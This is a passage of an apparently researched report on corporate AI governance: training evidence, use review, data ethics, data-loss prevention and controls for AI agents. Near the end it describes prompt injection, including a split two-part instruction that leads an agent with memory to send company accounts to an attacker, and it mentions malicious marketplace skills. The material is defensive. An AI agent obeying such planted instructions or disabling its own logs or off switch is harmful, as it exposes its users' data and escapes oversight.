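Most of these employers measure attendance, completion or satisfaction. At OpenSky, 85 per cent of participants in one set of client surveys found the training helpful. EnBW, a German energy company, reports a marked improvement in standardised tests but gives no figures. Satisfied participants may still have learned little, and those who score better straight after a course may later forget what they learned.

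Comparing organisations does not show whether the training works, either. The Commission published an analysis of the repository with ARISA, an EU-funded project on AI skills. According to a reader's comment under the announcement, the analysis suggests that organisations with mature AI governance also have more structured training. The commenter asks whether the training led to the maturity or the reverse, which the pattern alone cannot show.

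For *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK*, Ameen (2026) worked with the government agency Skills England to hold 23 workshops with nearly 150 organisations, write ten case studies and survey 536 respondents. These methods cannot establish what works as firmly as the title implies. Ameen concludes that learners engage more when training uses their real tasks, and that older workers engage more confidently when it is well paced. She also warns that many courses teach particular tools, which soon change, when workers need judgement they can apply to new tools.

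Those conclusions are plausible, but they rest on the opinion and experience of people who run training, since Ameen did not compare trained with untrained staff. She recruited the survey's respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 97 per cent of them said their organisation already used AI. The survey is a better guide to what hinders training (42 per cent named cost) than to what training achieves.

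A randomised trial would give firmer answers. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* describes a design that an employer could copy, although the paper is about education. The researchers profile and test the participants, assign a short self-directed programme at random (lasting three working days, for example), and test everyone again. The initial profile lets them compare people's view of their own ability with their test results, which a satisfaction survey cannot do. The main outcome is performance on tasks, so a good result would not show whether people keep confidential data out of their prompts.

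An employer that introduces a course one department at a time could run a similar trial cheaply by choosing the order of departments at random and comparing those that have taken the course with those still waiting. On an enterprise account, it could count how often each group tried to paste client data into a prompt.

### Evidence from phishing training

The closest well-measured case is training against phishing, in which emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. It is only an analogy for AI training, but both give busy employees the same kind of short online course.

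Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated attacks at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. In 2023 its security staff sent 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups, about one fake phishing email a month. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave advice that was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

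The trained groups clicked on fake links 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. The click rate for the holiday email was 31.0 per cent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 per cent in the four trained groups. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked on at least one fake link.

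More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than people who had received interactive training without completing any. This could be because the teaching worked or because careful people are more likely to finish training. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But a static page needed only a click at the bottom, while interactive training required an answer to every question, so the people who completed it may just have been more patient.

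Ho and colleagues' results on yearly refreshers are relevant to annual AI courses. All staff there must take a security course every year, and their renewal dates fall at different times. The study found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and how likely they were to click. People in their first month after the course did about as well as people who were overdue. The comparison was not randomised, and everyone in it had taken the course at some point, so it cannot rule out a small benefit that lasts for years. But it suggests that repeating the same course twice as often would achieve little.

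UC San Diego publicised the study under the title *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. The title slightly overstates the result, because the training pages did prevent some clicks.

The phishing results are a stronger reason to doubt that a course will make people check AI answers carefully than to doubt that it can teach them the data tiers. Checking an answer is much more like spotting a phishing email, because people have to notice something false while they are busy with something else. Nobody is trying to trick the analyst into pasting a contract into a chatbot, and the rule she needs is simple, so a short lesson may well stick. She also gets an account at the end of her course, whereas the hospital's staff could close the page and go back to work.

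### The case for training

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier research supported phishing training. In laboratory studies, volunteers got better at recognising fake emails. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found that those which spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, although careful organisations may also take more of other precautions. The benefits tended to fade, and scores on security quizzes returned to their old level after four or five months. In a later experiment by other researchers, emails that only warned of consequences for failing worked as well as training, which suggests that people mainly needed reminding.

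In *Out Phishing* (2025), an article in the trade magazine HealthTech, UC San Diego Health's own security chief, Scott Currie, still wants training. He regards some successful attacks as inevitable and tries to limit the risk through both technology and training. The hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defences caught 99.9 per cent of the rest, about 15,000 potentially malicious messages could still get through, and only employees could stop those.

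The experiment's small effect looks more useful at that scale. If real attacks fooled people at the same rates as the simulated ones, a 1.7-percentage-point drop in the click rate across 15,000 emails would mean about 255 fewer clicks a month. But an attacker may need only one click, so the hospital would still have to plan for a break-in.

One reason to train employees in AI use is that software can block some confidential uploads but cannot reliably tell when a summary has left out a termination clause. Training is also cheap. A 25-minute course for 1,000 employees takes about 417 working hours, roughly a quarter of one person's year, and a single disclosure of trade secrets could easily cost more. Employees also deserve to hear the rules before anyone disciplines them for a breach. This fairness argument holds even if the course changes nobody's habits, but it justifies only a short course.

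### Passing a test about AI

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG Australia caught a partner using AI to cheat in an internal course about using AI. The firm fined the unnamed partner A$10,000 and ordered a resit, according to the Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

The partner, a registered company auditor, took the compulsory course in July 2025, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. The course materials recommended downloading a reference manual. The partner broke the firm's rules by uploading the manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question, and KPMG's monitoring detected this in August. The firm had identified 28 cases of AI-related misconduct that financial year. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, called the use of AI in internal tests "a very hard thing to get on top of", according to International Accounting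 Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner*.

Uploading a long document and asking questions about it is an ordinary, sensible way to use these tools, and many prompting courses teach it. The partner evidently had that skill. But the exam was meant to test what the partner knew without help, and if KPMG had not been monitoring, it would have had a completion record that did not show this.

Staff at KPMG Australia cheated on internal tests before chatbots existed. In 2021 the American audit regulator fined the firm $450,000 over auditors' cheating (Soyoung Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). AI probably makes cheating easier, since staff no longer have to find a colleague who knows the answers.

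EU law doesn't require employers to measure what their staff know about AI, according to the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* (2025). Employers who do will learn little from a multiple-choice quiz that people take alone at their desks. Workday warns that knowledge tests can be unreliable for judging whether training worked, and is looking for ways to link its courses to measurable results.

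A better test would allow the chatbot and grade how people use its answers. The freezer company could give each trainee a supply contract and a chatbot's summary of it, with one date wrong and one clause missing, and see who finds both errors. It could also give them five documents and ask which tool each may be entered into. Trainees could use a chatbot to look for the errors, and those who then confirmed them in the contract would have shown the habit the course is meant to teach. Repeating the exercise three months later with new documents would show how much of the training had lasted.

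### Help while people work

Because people forget what courses teach, some employers put part of the teaching into the work. Workday's product developers get guidance on responsible AI at set checkpoints in a project, when they need it for the next task. They then document how they followed it. Jinfo's *Training end users in AI* (2026), a report on how organisations teach staff to respect licences when they use AI, also found a growing need to move from policy-based training to guidance within everyday work.

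Software designers are trying something similar with over-reliance, the habit of accepting an AI tool's output without enough scrutiny. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests features that make writers stop and think about an AI assistant's plan before they go along with it. The paper's review of earlier research found that users often disengage when they most need to pay attention, which is a reason to intervene at that moment. But it also found that adding explanations to an AI tool can make over-reliance worse by increasing people's confidence in the tool. Employers therefore need to test on-screen guidance as carefully as they would a course.

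## How tools and uses are approved, and where data ethics comes in

In use review, somebody in the organisation checks a proposed tool, or a new use of an existing one, before staff may go ahead. Employers need this as well as training and access gates because a well-trained person with an approved account can still propose a bad use. The freezer company's analyst could pass both her courses and then ask the chatbot which of her colleagues are likely to resign, and her training record would not help anyone decide whether to allow it.

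Approving a tool establishes where the data goes and on what terms, but not what staff may do with the tool's answers.

### From the request to the register

A review usually starts with an intake form, on which the employee names the tool, describes the task and says who will rely on the result. The description matters most, because a vague one such as "improve efficiency" doesn't help the reviewer assess the request. "Draft replies to customers who report a freezer alarm, for a technician to check before sending" shows what data is involved, who will read the output and how it will be checked.

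The reviewer then considers four subjects:

- **Data:** which tier the material belongs to, whether the task needs all of it, and whether the employer may use it for this purpose.
- **Vendor:** the terms on training, retention and location, and whether the vendor passes data to other companies.
- **People affected:** who suffers if the answer is wrong, whether they know that AI is involved, and how they can object.
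- **Reversibility:** how soon anyone would notice a mistake, and whether they could undo it.

Uses of generative AI that look alike often differ in how easily mistakes can be reversed. If a chatbot sends a repair request to the wrong team, a technician can forward it. But if it puts the wrong temperature in a safety notice emailed to 400 hospitals, samples may thaw before the correction arrives.

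Next, the reviewer sorts the use by risk. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) describes how the drug maker AstraZeneca classified its AI systems as low, medium or high risk, with stricter requirements for higher levels. The company first spent "countless meetings" deciding which systems to classify. The definition of AI had to be broad enough to catch risky systems without creating pointless paperwork for others. AstraZeneca eventually gave up on a precise definition and wrote guidance describing the kinds of system its rules cover.

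The risk level usually determines who decides whether to approve a use. A manager can approve a low-risk use, a privacy or security officer might handle a medium-risk one, and a committee decides on the rest. Whoever decides should give reasons and name an owner who is responsible for the use from then on.

The decision goes into a register, an internal list of uses with the tool, purpose, owner, data tier, conditions and date of the next check. When Anthropic tightened its retention terms in June 2026, a company with a good register could have looked up which uses depended on zero retention instead of emailing everybody to find out. The Australian finance department has a narrower version of this, a rule on registering sensitive uses of Copilot. The register should also include refusals, so that a different reviewer who gets the same request can see it was turned down.

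The owner re-checks the use on a set date, and sooner if the vendor changes the model or something goes wrong. A use can also change after it is approved. Suppose the company lets a chatbot summarise customer complaints for a monthly report, and a manager starts using the summaries to judge the technicians mentioned in the complaints. He may not think to ask for a new review because the tool and the data are the same, but the use now affects the technicians' careers.

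### Allowed, allowed with conditions, forbidden

Reviewers normally have three answers available. At the freezer company, they might give them as follows.

| Proposed use | Answer | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a meeting agenda in the enterprise account | Allowed | Internal material, and mistakes are obvious |
| Suggest titles for a public brochure | Allowed | Nothing confidential, and a person picks one |
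| Draft replies to customers | With conditions | A technician checks each reply before sending it |
| Summarise a supplier's contract | With conditions | The contract permits it, and a lawyer compares the summary with the original |
| Write code for the stock database | With conditions | No passwords in prompts, and a second developer reviews the code |
| Guess employees' moods from video calls | Forbidden | Intrusive, unreliable, and staff could hardly refuse |
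| Write customer reviews of the company's own freezers | Forbidden | Deceives buyers |
| Put a hospital's patient records into a consumer account | Forbidden | The company has no control over the copy |

Conditions work only if someone can check whether staff have met them. "Use with care" does not work as a condition because no one could show that an employee had broken it.

The first two forbidden uses in that group would pass a purely technical security check, because an enterprise account could handle the video calls or write the fake reviews without leaking anything.

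### What companies mean by data ethics

Companies use the term "data ethics" for questions that remain once a use is lawful and secure. *Data Ethics in Business*, from Denmark's Agency of Digital Government, gives examples: whether consumers know how a company uses their data and consider it fair, whether the company collects more than it needs, and how it decides when to delete data. The agency wants companies to notice and think about these questions, and does not try to define right and wrong.

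Suppose the company's freezers send temperature logs back to the factory so that technicians can spot faults. The sales team wants to use a chatbot to find hospitals in the logs whose staff often leave the freezer doors open, so that it can sell them training. The contract allows the company to analyse the logs, and the chatbot runs in a secure account, so a reviewer whose form covers only legal and security questions would approve the plan. But the hospitals supplied the logs to get their freezers repaired, and a head of laboratory who received the sales call might well feel spied on.

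Data ethics overlaps with the law. European data protection law already requires companies to use personal data fairly, for a defined purpose and only as far as necessary, so one that treats these requirements as optional may be breaking the law. Data ethics has more to add where the law is looser, as with logs that contain no personal data.

### Turning principles into duties

The *AI Ethics Principles* (2022) of IFPMA, the pharmaceutical industry's international federation, are guardrails for member companies to adapt and put into practice. Each company must then do the harder work of turning the principles into duties, by telling staff what to do differently in terms specific enough that a reviewer could establish that someone had broken them.

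The bank HSBC (2024) publishes seven principles on data and AI, each with more specific commitments. They differ a good deal on that test.

| Commitment by HSBC | Could a reviewer tell whether staff had kept it? |
|---|---|
| Identify the legitimate purpose of any use | Yes, if they must write the purpose down |
| Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards | Yes, from the test records |
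| Apply the same governance to outside vendors' products as to the bank's own | Yes, by comparing how the bank reviewed each |
| Seek to detect unfair bias and minimise it | Partly. She can see whether they looked, but the principles set no limit on what may remain |
| Ask what a customer or employee would find reasonable | Only if somebody records the answer |
| Consider the impact on society | Hardly |

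One of HSBC's commitments is not to use AI decision-making for any purpose that it could not justify if people made the decisions. This rules out some bad ideas quickly, though it covers only the purpose of a use and not the method.

According to HSBC's *Our conduct*, the principles are meant to raise awareness and make decisions about data and AI more consistent and predictable. General principles can raise awareness, but predictable decisions need procedures. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial data, reported that the bank was writing the principles into its risk and control framework, the internal checks that banks use for other risks. This matters more to staff than the published wording, because a control normally has someone responsible for it and a way to test it.

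In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published principles calling for AI systems that are fair, secure and respectful of privacy. The company should be able to explain how a system works and who answers for it, and the system should serve people and benefit society. Mökander and colleagues report that, to make these principles usable, the company added compliance documents that break each one into more concrete requirements, a playbook for developing and testing systems, an internal consultancy, an "AI resolution board" and an outside audit. The risk levels gave staff definite duties. Fairness was harder to apply because the company had no agreed way to measure it, and a reviewer seems unlikely to reject a project solely because it does too little to benefit society. AstraZeneca has since added staff training, including an accreditation pathway for generative AI, according to the business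 school IMD.

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has data ethics principles meant to maximise benefits and minimise harm for individuals and society, but no employee could be sure of having followed them. The company is extending its data protection programme to cover data and AI ethics through policies, training, monitoring and audits. This is sensible because its compliance office already knows how to check whether people follow privacy rules. Its Swiss competitor Novartis also extended its rules in stages, with a code of ethics in 2019, a commitment on AI in 2021, and a revised code covering data and AI in 2024.

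Jiao and colleagues' collection of 160 documents on generative AI includes statements from HSBC and AstraZeneca, although AstraZeneca wrote its principles two years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Denmark's reporting rule

Denmark requires large companies to report publicly on data ethics under section 99 d of the Financial Statements Act (Retsinformation, 2026, consolidated version of 23 March 2026). A large company with a data ethics policy must describe the policy and its work on data ethics in the management's review in its annual report. A company without a policy must explain why. A parent company can report for its whole group. Parliament adopted the rule on 26 May 2020 (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven*, 2020), and the Agency of Digital Government dates the first reporting to 2021.

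Companies must therefore report on data ethics, but they need not have a policy. The Agency of Digital Government says they may adopt one or handle the questions case by case. The *Data Ethics Policy* of Danish Crown, a large meat producer, also serves as the company's statement under section 99 d. It comes in seven languages, so staff abroad can presumably read it.

A published statement shows investors and journalists that management has considered data ethics, or at least that the company has written about it. *Datagrundlag, metode, prompt og valideringsresultater* describes how the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen checked annual reports for 2023. Its analysts first searched for terms such as "dataetik" (data ethics) and "§99d", to reduce the computing needed for GPT-4. The search finds companies that mention data ethics, but an employee could work at one of them for years without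 seeing the policy.

The data-ethics reporting rule probably won't last much longer. In Folketinget's *Høringsnotat vedrørende lovforslag om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2025), the business ministry responded to insurers who objected to reporting on data ethics under two sets of rules. It said the requirement was a special Danish rule that did not implement the EU's directive on sustainability reporting, and promised to consider the insurers' request in a later reform. By August 2026 the financial regulator had drafted accounting rules for banks that left out the data-ethics statement. Finans Danmark's *Høringssvar til udkast til ny regnskabsbekendtgørelse* (2026) welcomed the change on behalf of the banks and described it as mirroring amendments to the Financial Statements Act, which implies that other large companies will lose the duty too. Those amendments should apply to financial years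 starting on or after 1 January 2027, according to Landbrug & Fødevarer's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2026), a response from the farming and food industry. If parliament passes them as planned, annual reports for 2026 will be the last that need the statement.

### Ranking job applicants' letters

Suppose the freezer company advertises for a service technician and receives 140 application letters. The service manager wants the enterprise chatbot to rank them so that he can read only the best 20, because reading all 140 at four minutes each would take him more than nine hours. He fills in the intake form honestly, and the reviewer goes through her questions.

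The data is personal and therefore confidential. Some letters will mention an illness, a pregnancy or a trade union, details the chatbot doesn't need to judge a technician. The vendor's terms are acceptable because the enterprise contract rules out training on the letters and lets the company delete them. So far the request looks much like others she has approved.

The people affected are outsiders who have no say in the matter, and a mistake would be nearly impossible to notice. The manager would see only the 20 applicants the chatbot ranked highest, and a good technician ranked 87th would be rejected with no reason to suspect a mistake.

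The reviewer also asks what the ranking would measure. The letters are mostly evidence of writing ability, but the job is repairing freezers. Applicants who learned English late would probably do worse, as would anyone who wrote the letter without a chatbot's help. She could test the ranking's consistency by running 30 old letters through the chatbot repeatedly, changing only the names or the order of the letters. If the same letter moves from 5th place to 19th, the ranking is partly noise. Even a stable ranking would not prove that the chatbot picks good technicians, because the company knows how well its past recruits worked out but not how the people it turned down would have done.

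HSBC's prohibition would not stop the plan, since a manager may legitimately rank letters himself. Asking what applicants would find reasonable is more useful. Most would accept software that sorts their letters by date, but many would object to software that rejects them without anyone reading their letters. The manager would probably not want to explain that practice in the job advertisement.

The reviewer places the request in the highest risk group, where the EU's AI Act also puts software for evaluating job candidates. She could approve it on the condition that the manager reads every letter before he sees the ranking. That would protect applicants from the worst mistakes, but he would no longer save the nine hours he wanted to. So she refuses the ranking. She lets him use the chatbot, without any applicant's data, to turn the job description into a short list of requirements, such as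 a driving licence and a certificate for handling refrigerants. The company then puts those requirements on its application form as yes-or-no questions. A person checks the answers and reads the letters of everybody who qualifies.

Her entry in the register records the refusal, the reason and the alternative, so next month a sales manager with 90 applicants can find it without filling in the form.

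### Whether principles and boards change anything

Critics say that principles and ethics boards mostly improve a company's image. Mökander and colleagues offer some evidence for this, although three of the five authors worked for AstraZeneca and the company funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. They accept that principles alone cannot ensure ethical use. They report that companies already have plenty of good tools, such as standard forms for documenting models and datasets, but typically don't coordinate or enforce their use. They also warn that measuring progress by procedures tends to turn governance into box-ticking.

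AstraZeneca set up the consultancy and the resolution board to share good practice, educate staff and monitor the governance of AI projects. The article does not mention either body having the power to stop a project. It reports that the effort involved about four full-time staff and some 2,000 hours of employees' time on the audit, a little over one person's working year. It does not say how many projects were changed or abandoned as a result.

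The article's best reply is that developers and clinical experts found that the principles made them think about their projects in new ways. That is useful if it leads them to drop a bad feature early, when changes are easier to make, but the article gives no example of this. A company could get better evidence from its own register by counting refusals, conditional approvals and uses that owners withdrew after a re-check. If a board has approved every request for two years, either staff propose only good ideas or the board's reviews have no real effect.

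An ethics board is more likely to affect decisions if its refusal is binding, or if an executive who overrules it must sign a written explanation. Staff also need a way to raise concerns without being blamed, as Mökander and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the board hears only about projects that their owners choose to submit.

### Slow reviews and how to shorten them

The opposite complaint is that review has too much effect, because it takes so long that staff give up and use a consumer account. The National Cyber Security Centre describes shadow AI as staff adopting tools faster than their employers can assess them. That is good reason to expect this problem, but the Centre's account does not measure how many people turn to consumer accounts because review is slow.

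Much of the delay arises because requests come in faster than committees can decide them. AstraZeneca's process dealt with AI systems that teams had built or bought, and the article describing it appeared in November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT. With a chatbot, any employee can come up with a new use within hours. If a company with 1,000 employees receives 200 requests a year and its committee decides eight at each monthly meeting, the committee will decide 96 that year. At the end of the year, 104 requests will be waiting, and a new applicant can expect an answer in 13 months.

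Pre-approved categories help most. The company publishes a list of uses that need no request, such as editing internal documents in the enterprise account, along with the conditions that apply. If the list covers 60 per cent of the requests, 80 are left, and the same committee can keep up. Australia similarly lets officials put routine information into public chatbots without a review of each use. But employees classify their own uses, and the service manager might have described his ranking as "summarising documents". Giving examples of what each category excludes and spot-checking a few uses each month reduce that risk.

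Employers can also review AI tools and uses within procedures they already have. Mökander and colleagues advise adding ethical questions to existing development and purchasing processes, because staff may see a duplicate process as unnecessary. For example, a buyer checking a vendor's security can ask about model training on the same call.

Fixed deadlines are useful only if the company decides in advance what happens when a reviewer misses one. For low-risk uses, no reply within five working days can count as approval, since the likely harm is small and the owner can withdraw the use later. If a use affects people's jobs or health, an unanswered request should go to a named executive, because automatic approval would reward a committee for ignoring its hardest cases. While waiting for a decision, the employee can usually start with public or invented data. The service manager could have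 tested his idea on ten made-up letters, and might have discovered for himself that the ranking changed each time he shuffled them.

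## Technical enforcement and the rules for AI agents

The freezer company's register shows that the reviewer refused the service manager's plan to rank job applicants' letters, but it does not stop him from pasting the letters into a chatbot. Employers therefore back their written rules with software that blocks, warns or keeps records. Each control works at one point between the employee and the model, so it misses prompts sent by another route.

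| Control | What it checks | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or redirecting | The web address a work computer requests | Refuses the page or opens the approved tool instead | Personal devices, unlisted sites, AI features inside approved software |
| Single sign-on | Who opens which approved tool | Ties each account to the company login | Personal accounts, and what staff type after logging in |
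| Sensitivity labels | The machine-readable mark on a file or email | Tell other software to keep the content out of AI answers | Unlabelled files, and text copied out of labelled ones |
| Data-loss prevention (DLP) | Outgoing text, for signs of protected data | Warns, redacts or blocks | Paraphrase, photographs, anything sent by a route it does not scan |
| Logging | Who used a tool and when, and sometimes what they wrote | Keeps a record for investigators | Everything outside the logged tool |

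### Blocking, logins and logs

A web filter checks each address a work computer requests against a list. Redirecting an employee to the approved tool is usually better than showing her an error page, because she still has a task to finish. Neither works on her personal phone.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff from 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Only one organisation had observed no unapproved use of AI, which it credited to early and comprehensive blocking. The blocking may instead have pushed staff onto personal devices, where the organisation would not see their use. Interviewees at other organisations said informal use continued after official tools arrived, including by administrators with elevated permissions.

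Web filters also miss AI features inside approved software. The text may go to the same address the program has always used, so there is nothing new for the filter to block. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count these unassessed features among the three main ways unapproved AI weakens security, along with data that leaves by unmonitored routes and use that leaves no record.

With single sign-on, staff open every approved tool with one company login, so the employer can see who has an account. Some vendors also let a company restrict logins from its network to its own workspace, which keeps staff out of their personal accounts on a work laptop.

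Logs do not directly prevent anything, but they help an employer find out what happened. An employer can use them to see what staff disclosed only if they include the text, which Argonne National Laboratory's logs leave out. However, full-text logs are another store of confidential material to protect, and the law limits how closely employers may monitor staff.

### Scanning prompts

Data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing content for protected data. According to Microsoft, administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, choose which types of sensitive information to detect, such as passport or payment card numbers. When an employee types such information into a prompt, Copilot either refuses to answer or, under a milder setting, answers without searching the web.

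This scanner checks only typed text. It blocks a message containing one customer's passport number but does not check an attached spreadsheet containing 500 passport numbers. Pattern-matching software also does little to catch paraphrase. A filter for names, for example, would probably miss the saleswoman's description of the hospital.

Staff also need to know why the tool refused. Microsoft warns that during the feature's trial period, the message in Word, Excel and PowerPoint might not make clear that a company policy caused the refusal. An employee who thinks the assistant is broken may well switch to a different one. Microsoft announced in a notice to administrators a consistent message for Copilot's chat services, telling users that an organisational policy restricted some content.

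### How many alarms are real

As an illustration, suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a day and 2 per cent contain restricted data. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No restricted data | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

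The scanner classifies about 95 per cent of prompts correctly, but only 180 of its 670 alarms (27 per cent) are for restricted prompts. Harmless prompts outnumber restricted ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

If the company blocks every flagged prompt, it still misses 20 restricted prompts a day and interrupts 490 pieces of ordinary work. If each interruption takes ten minutes, staff lose about 82 hours a day. Some will finish the job on their phones, where the scanner cannot check their prompts.

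A warning that lets the employee continue might take 15 seconds to read, so false alarms would take up about two hours of staff time a day. But if only half the people sending restricted data heed the warning, 90 of their 180 flagged prompts still go out, along with the 20 that the scanner missed. Staff will probably heed fewer warnings over time, since nearly three in four are wrong and people will get used to clicking past them.

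The choice between blocking and warning therefore depends on how reliable the alarm is for each type of data. Software can block payment card numbers with few mistakes, because the last digit is calculated from the others and only about one random number in ten passes the check. Alarms about "confidential business information" are much less certain and suit a warning, which leaves the decision to the employee, who knows what the document is. If the company cut its false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent, 65 per cent of alarms would be real, and blocking would be easier to justify.

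Good training lowers the share of alarms that are real. If staff learn the rules so well that only 20 of 10,000 prompts (0.2 per cent) contain restricted data, the scanner catches 18 of them and raises 499 false alarms, so about one alarm in 29 is real. The company would be safer, but the alerts would be almost useless to its security team.

### How labels fail

A sensitivity label works only if someone applies the right one and the software enforces it. Staff forget to apply labels or choose the wrong one, and a paragraph pasted from a labelled file into a chatbot usually loses the file's label.

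Label-based restrictions may also apply only in some places. Administrators can block Copilot from processing items with a given label, but according to Microsoft the block covers only files in two of its online storage services and emails sent since 1 January 2025, not calendar invitations. Copilot can still list an excluded file among its sources, so a title such as "Plan to close the Lyon office" would reveal sensitive information.

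In early 2026 the rule failed even for items it was supposed to cover. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) on Office365ITPros, a site for administrators of Microsoft's office software. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders seemed unaffected, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

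Microsoft told the BBC that the fault gave no one access to information they weren't already authorised to see, DIGIT reported. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS workers in England. According to GMX, the NHS said that emails processed by Copilot stayed with their authors and that no patient information had been exposed.

These statements are plausible, since people are allowed to read their own sent mail. But a company sets such a rule to keep the text out of AI processing altogether, and Copilot processed it. A summary can also lose the original email's label, so its recipients may not know that it is confidential.

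Office365ITPros pointed out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros ran a test that any administrator could easily repeat. It sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Companies that run such a test every month would not have to wait for the vendor to discover the next fault.

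### Files that were already open to everyone

An assistant can expose a file even when every control works. Copilot runs with the user's permissions, so it can use any document the user can open. Most employees can open far more documents than they know about.

Suppose that in 2019 someone in the freezer company's personnel department hurriedly saved a salary review in a folder that all staff could read. Nobody noticed for seven years because nobody had a reason to look there. Then a technician asks the assistant what service managers earn, and it finds the file in seconds. He has not broken into anything, and he may not realise that the answer came from a document he should not have access to.

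The lasting remedy is to correct the permissions, which is slow in a company with thousands of shared folders. In the meantime, administrators can label the most sensitive files and exclude them from Copilot. Office365ITPros also recommends a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole sites from Copilot. This setting doesn't change the old permissions, so the technician could still open the salary review if he came across it.

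### Why agents strain rules written for chat

Rules for chatbots rely on an employee to decide what to send and to read the answer before anything happens, but AI agents can take many steps in other software before anyone looks.

An agent needs permissions to do its work, and it may inherit its user's. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the popular agent OpenClaw can by default open any file that the person who installed it can open. Emails and files may then go automatically to an outside model without the user realising. A ban on pasting confidential text into a chatbot does not prevent this, because the employee pastes nothing. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* also relays a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that hackers who exploit an agent's weakness gain the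 data, services and privileges it holds.

Agents also read text written by strangers, such as emails and web pages. A language model receives this text together with its user's instructions, and it may follow an order hidden in the text. This attack is called prompt injection.

In an example from IMDA, an attacker splits a malicious instruction in two. The first part tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports. The second tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. An agent with long-term memory may store both and send the company's accounts to the attacker the next time somebody asks for a financial report. Each part looks reasonable alone, so a scanner or person checking them one at a time would probably let both through.

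Then the agent acts, and once it has emailed a bad summary to a customer, a duty to check AI output comes too late.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent that began as a hobby project and appeared in November 2025, is a public example of these weaknesses. It takes instructions through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Slack. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026). By default, OpenClaw may follow instructions from anyone who can post in a Slack channel it has joined.

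Users extend the OpenClaw agent with "skills", files of instructions and code that they can download from a public marketplace. According to IMDA, a security company found 341 malicious skills in the marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some carried software that steals data from Apple computers. By late April, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than 100 of them rated high and over ten critical.

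Some employers restricted the AI agent OpenClaw before these figures were available. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces part of a Wired report in which Jason Grad, who runs the start-up Massive, told his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. He sent the warning on 26 January, before any of them had installed it, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site that summarised the same report. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

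The AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, but the Wired report supports only an instruction from one executive to one team. That is still a serious sanction, though not evidence of a company-wide rule.

CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* bans staff from installing OpenClaw, Moltbook, Moltbot, Clawdbot or any related tool on company devices or in any environment the company manages. Three of these names refer to the same agent, which was renamed twice within weeks. Moltbook is included by mistake, since it is a separate website where agents post messages. The notice describes these tools as able to connect to email, run commands and install extensions. A ban on any unapproved program with those abilities would have stayed useful for longer than a list of names.

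IMDA advises companies to run OpenClaw on a separate device or an isolated cloud computer, with accounts created for the agent and only the files it needs, rather than avoid such agents altogether. The agent should not have access to the off switch or the logs, since an agent that can disable them is not under control. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts.

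### The rules that organisations added

Singapore launched a broader framework for agents on 22 January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies. A revised version followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance, not law. It recommends that organisations limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable, build in technical controls, and prepare users. The examples are companies' descriptions of their own systems, so they show how the systems are designed but offer little independent evidence that they work.

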